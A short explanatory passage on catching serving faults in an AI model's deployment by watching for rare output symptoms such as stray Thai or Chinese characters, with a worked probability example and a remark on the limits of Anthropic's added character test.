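When the deciding variable can't be logged, a better output score can help. Stray Thai or Chinese characters almost never appear in a normal English answer, so a fault that produces them stands out even when it affects only a small share of answers. Suppose they appear once in a million answers before a fault and once in 10,000 after it. The chance of seeing at least one case in 30,000 answers is then 3% before the fault and 95% after it. Analysts can detect the fault this way without knowing which server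 caused it. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test catches only symptoms that someone has thought of, so it will miss a misrouted request that gets a weaker answer in fluent English.
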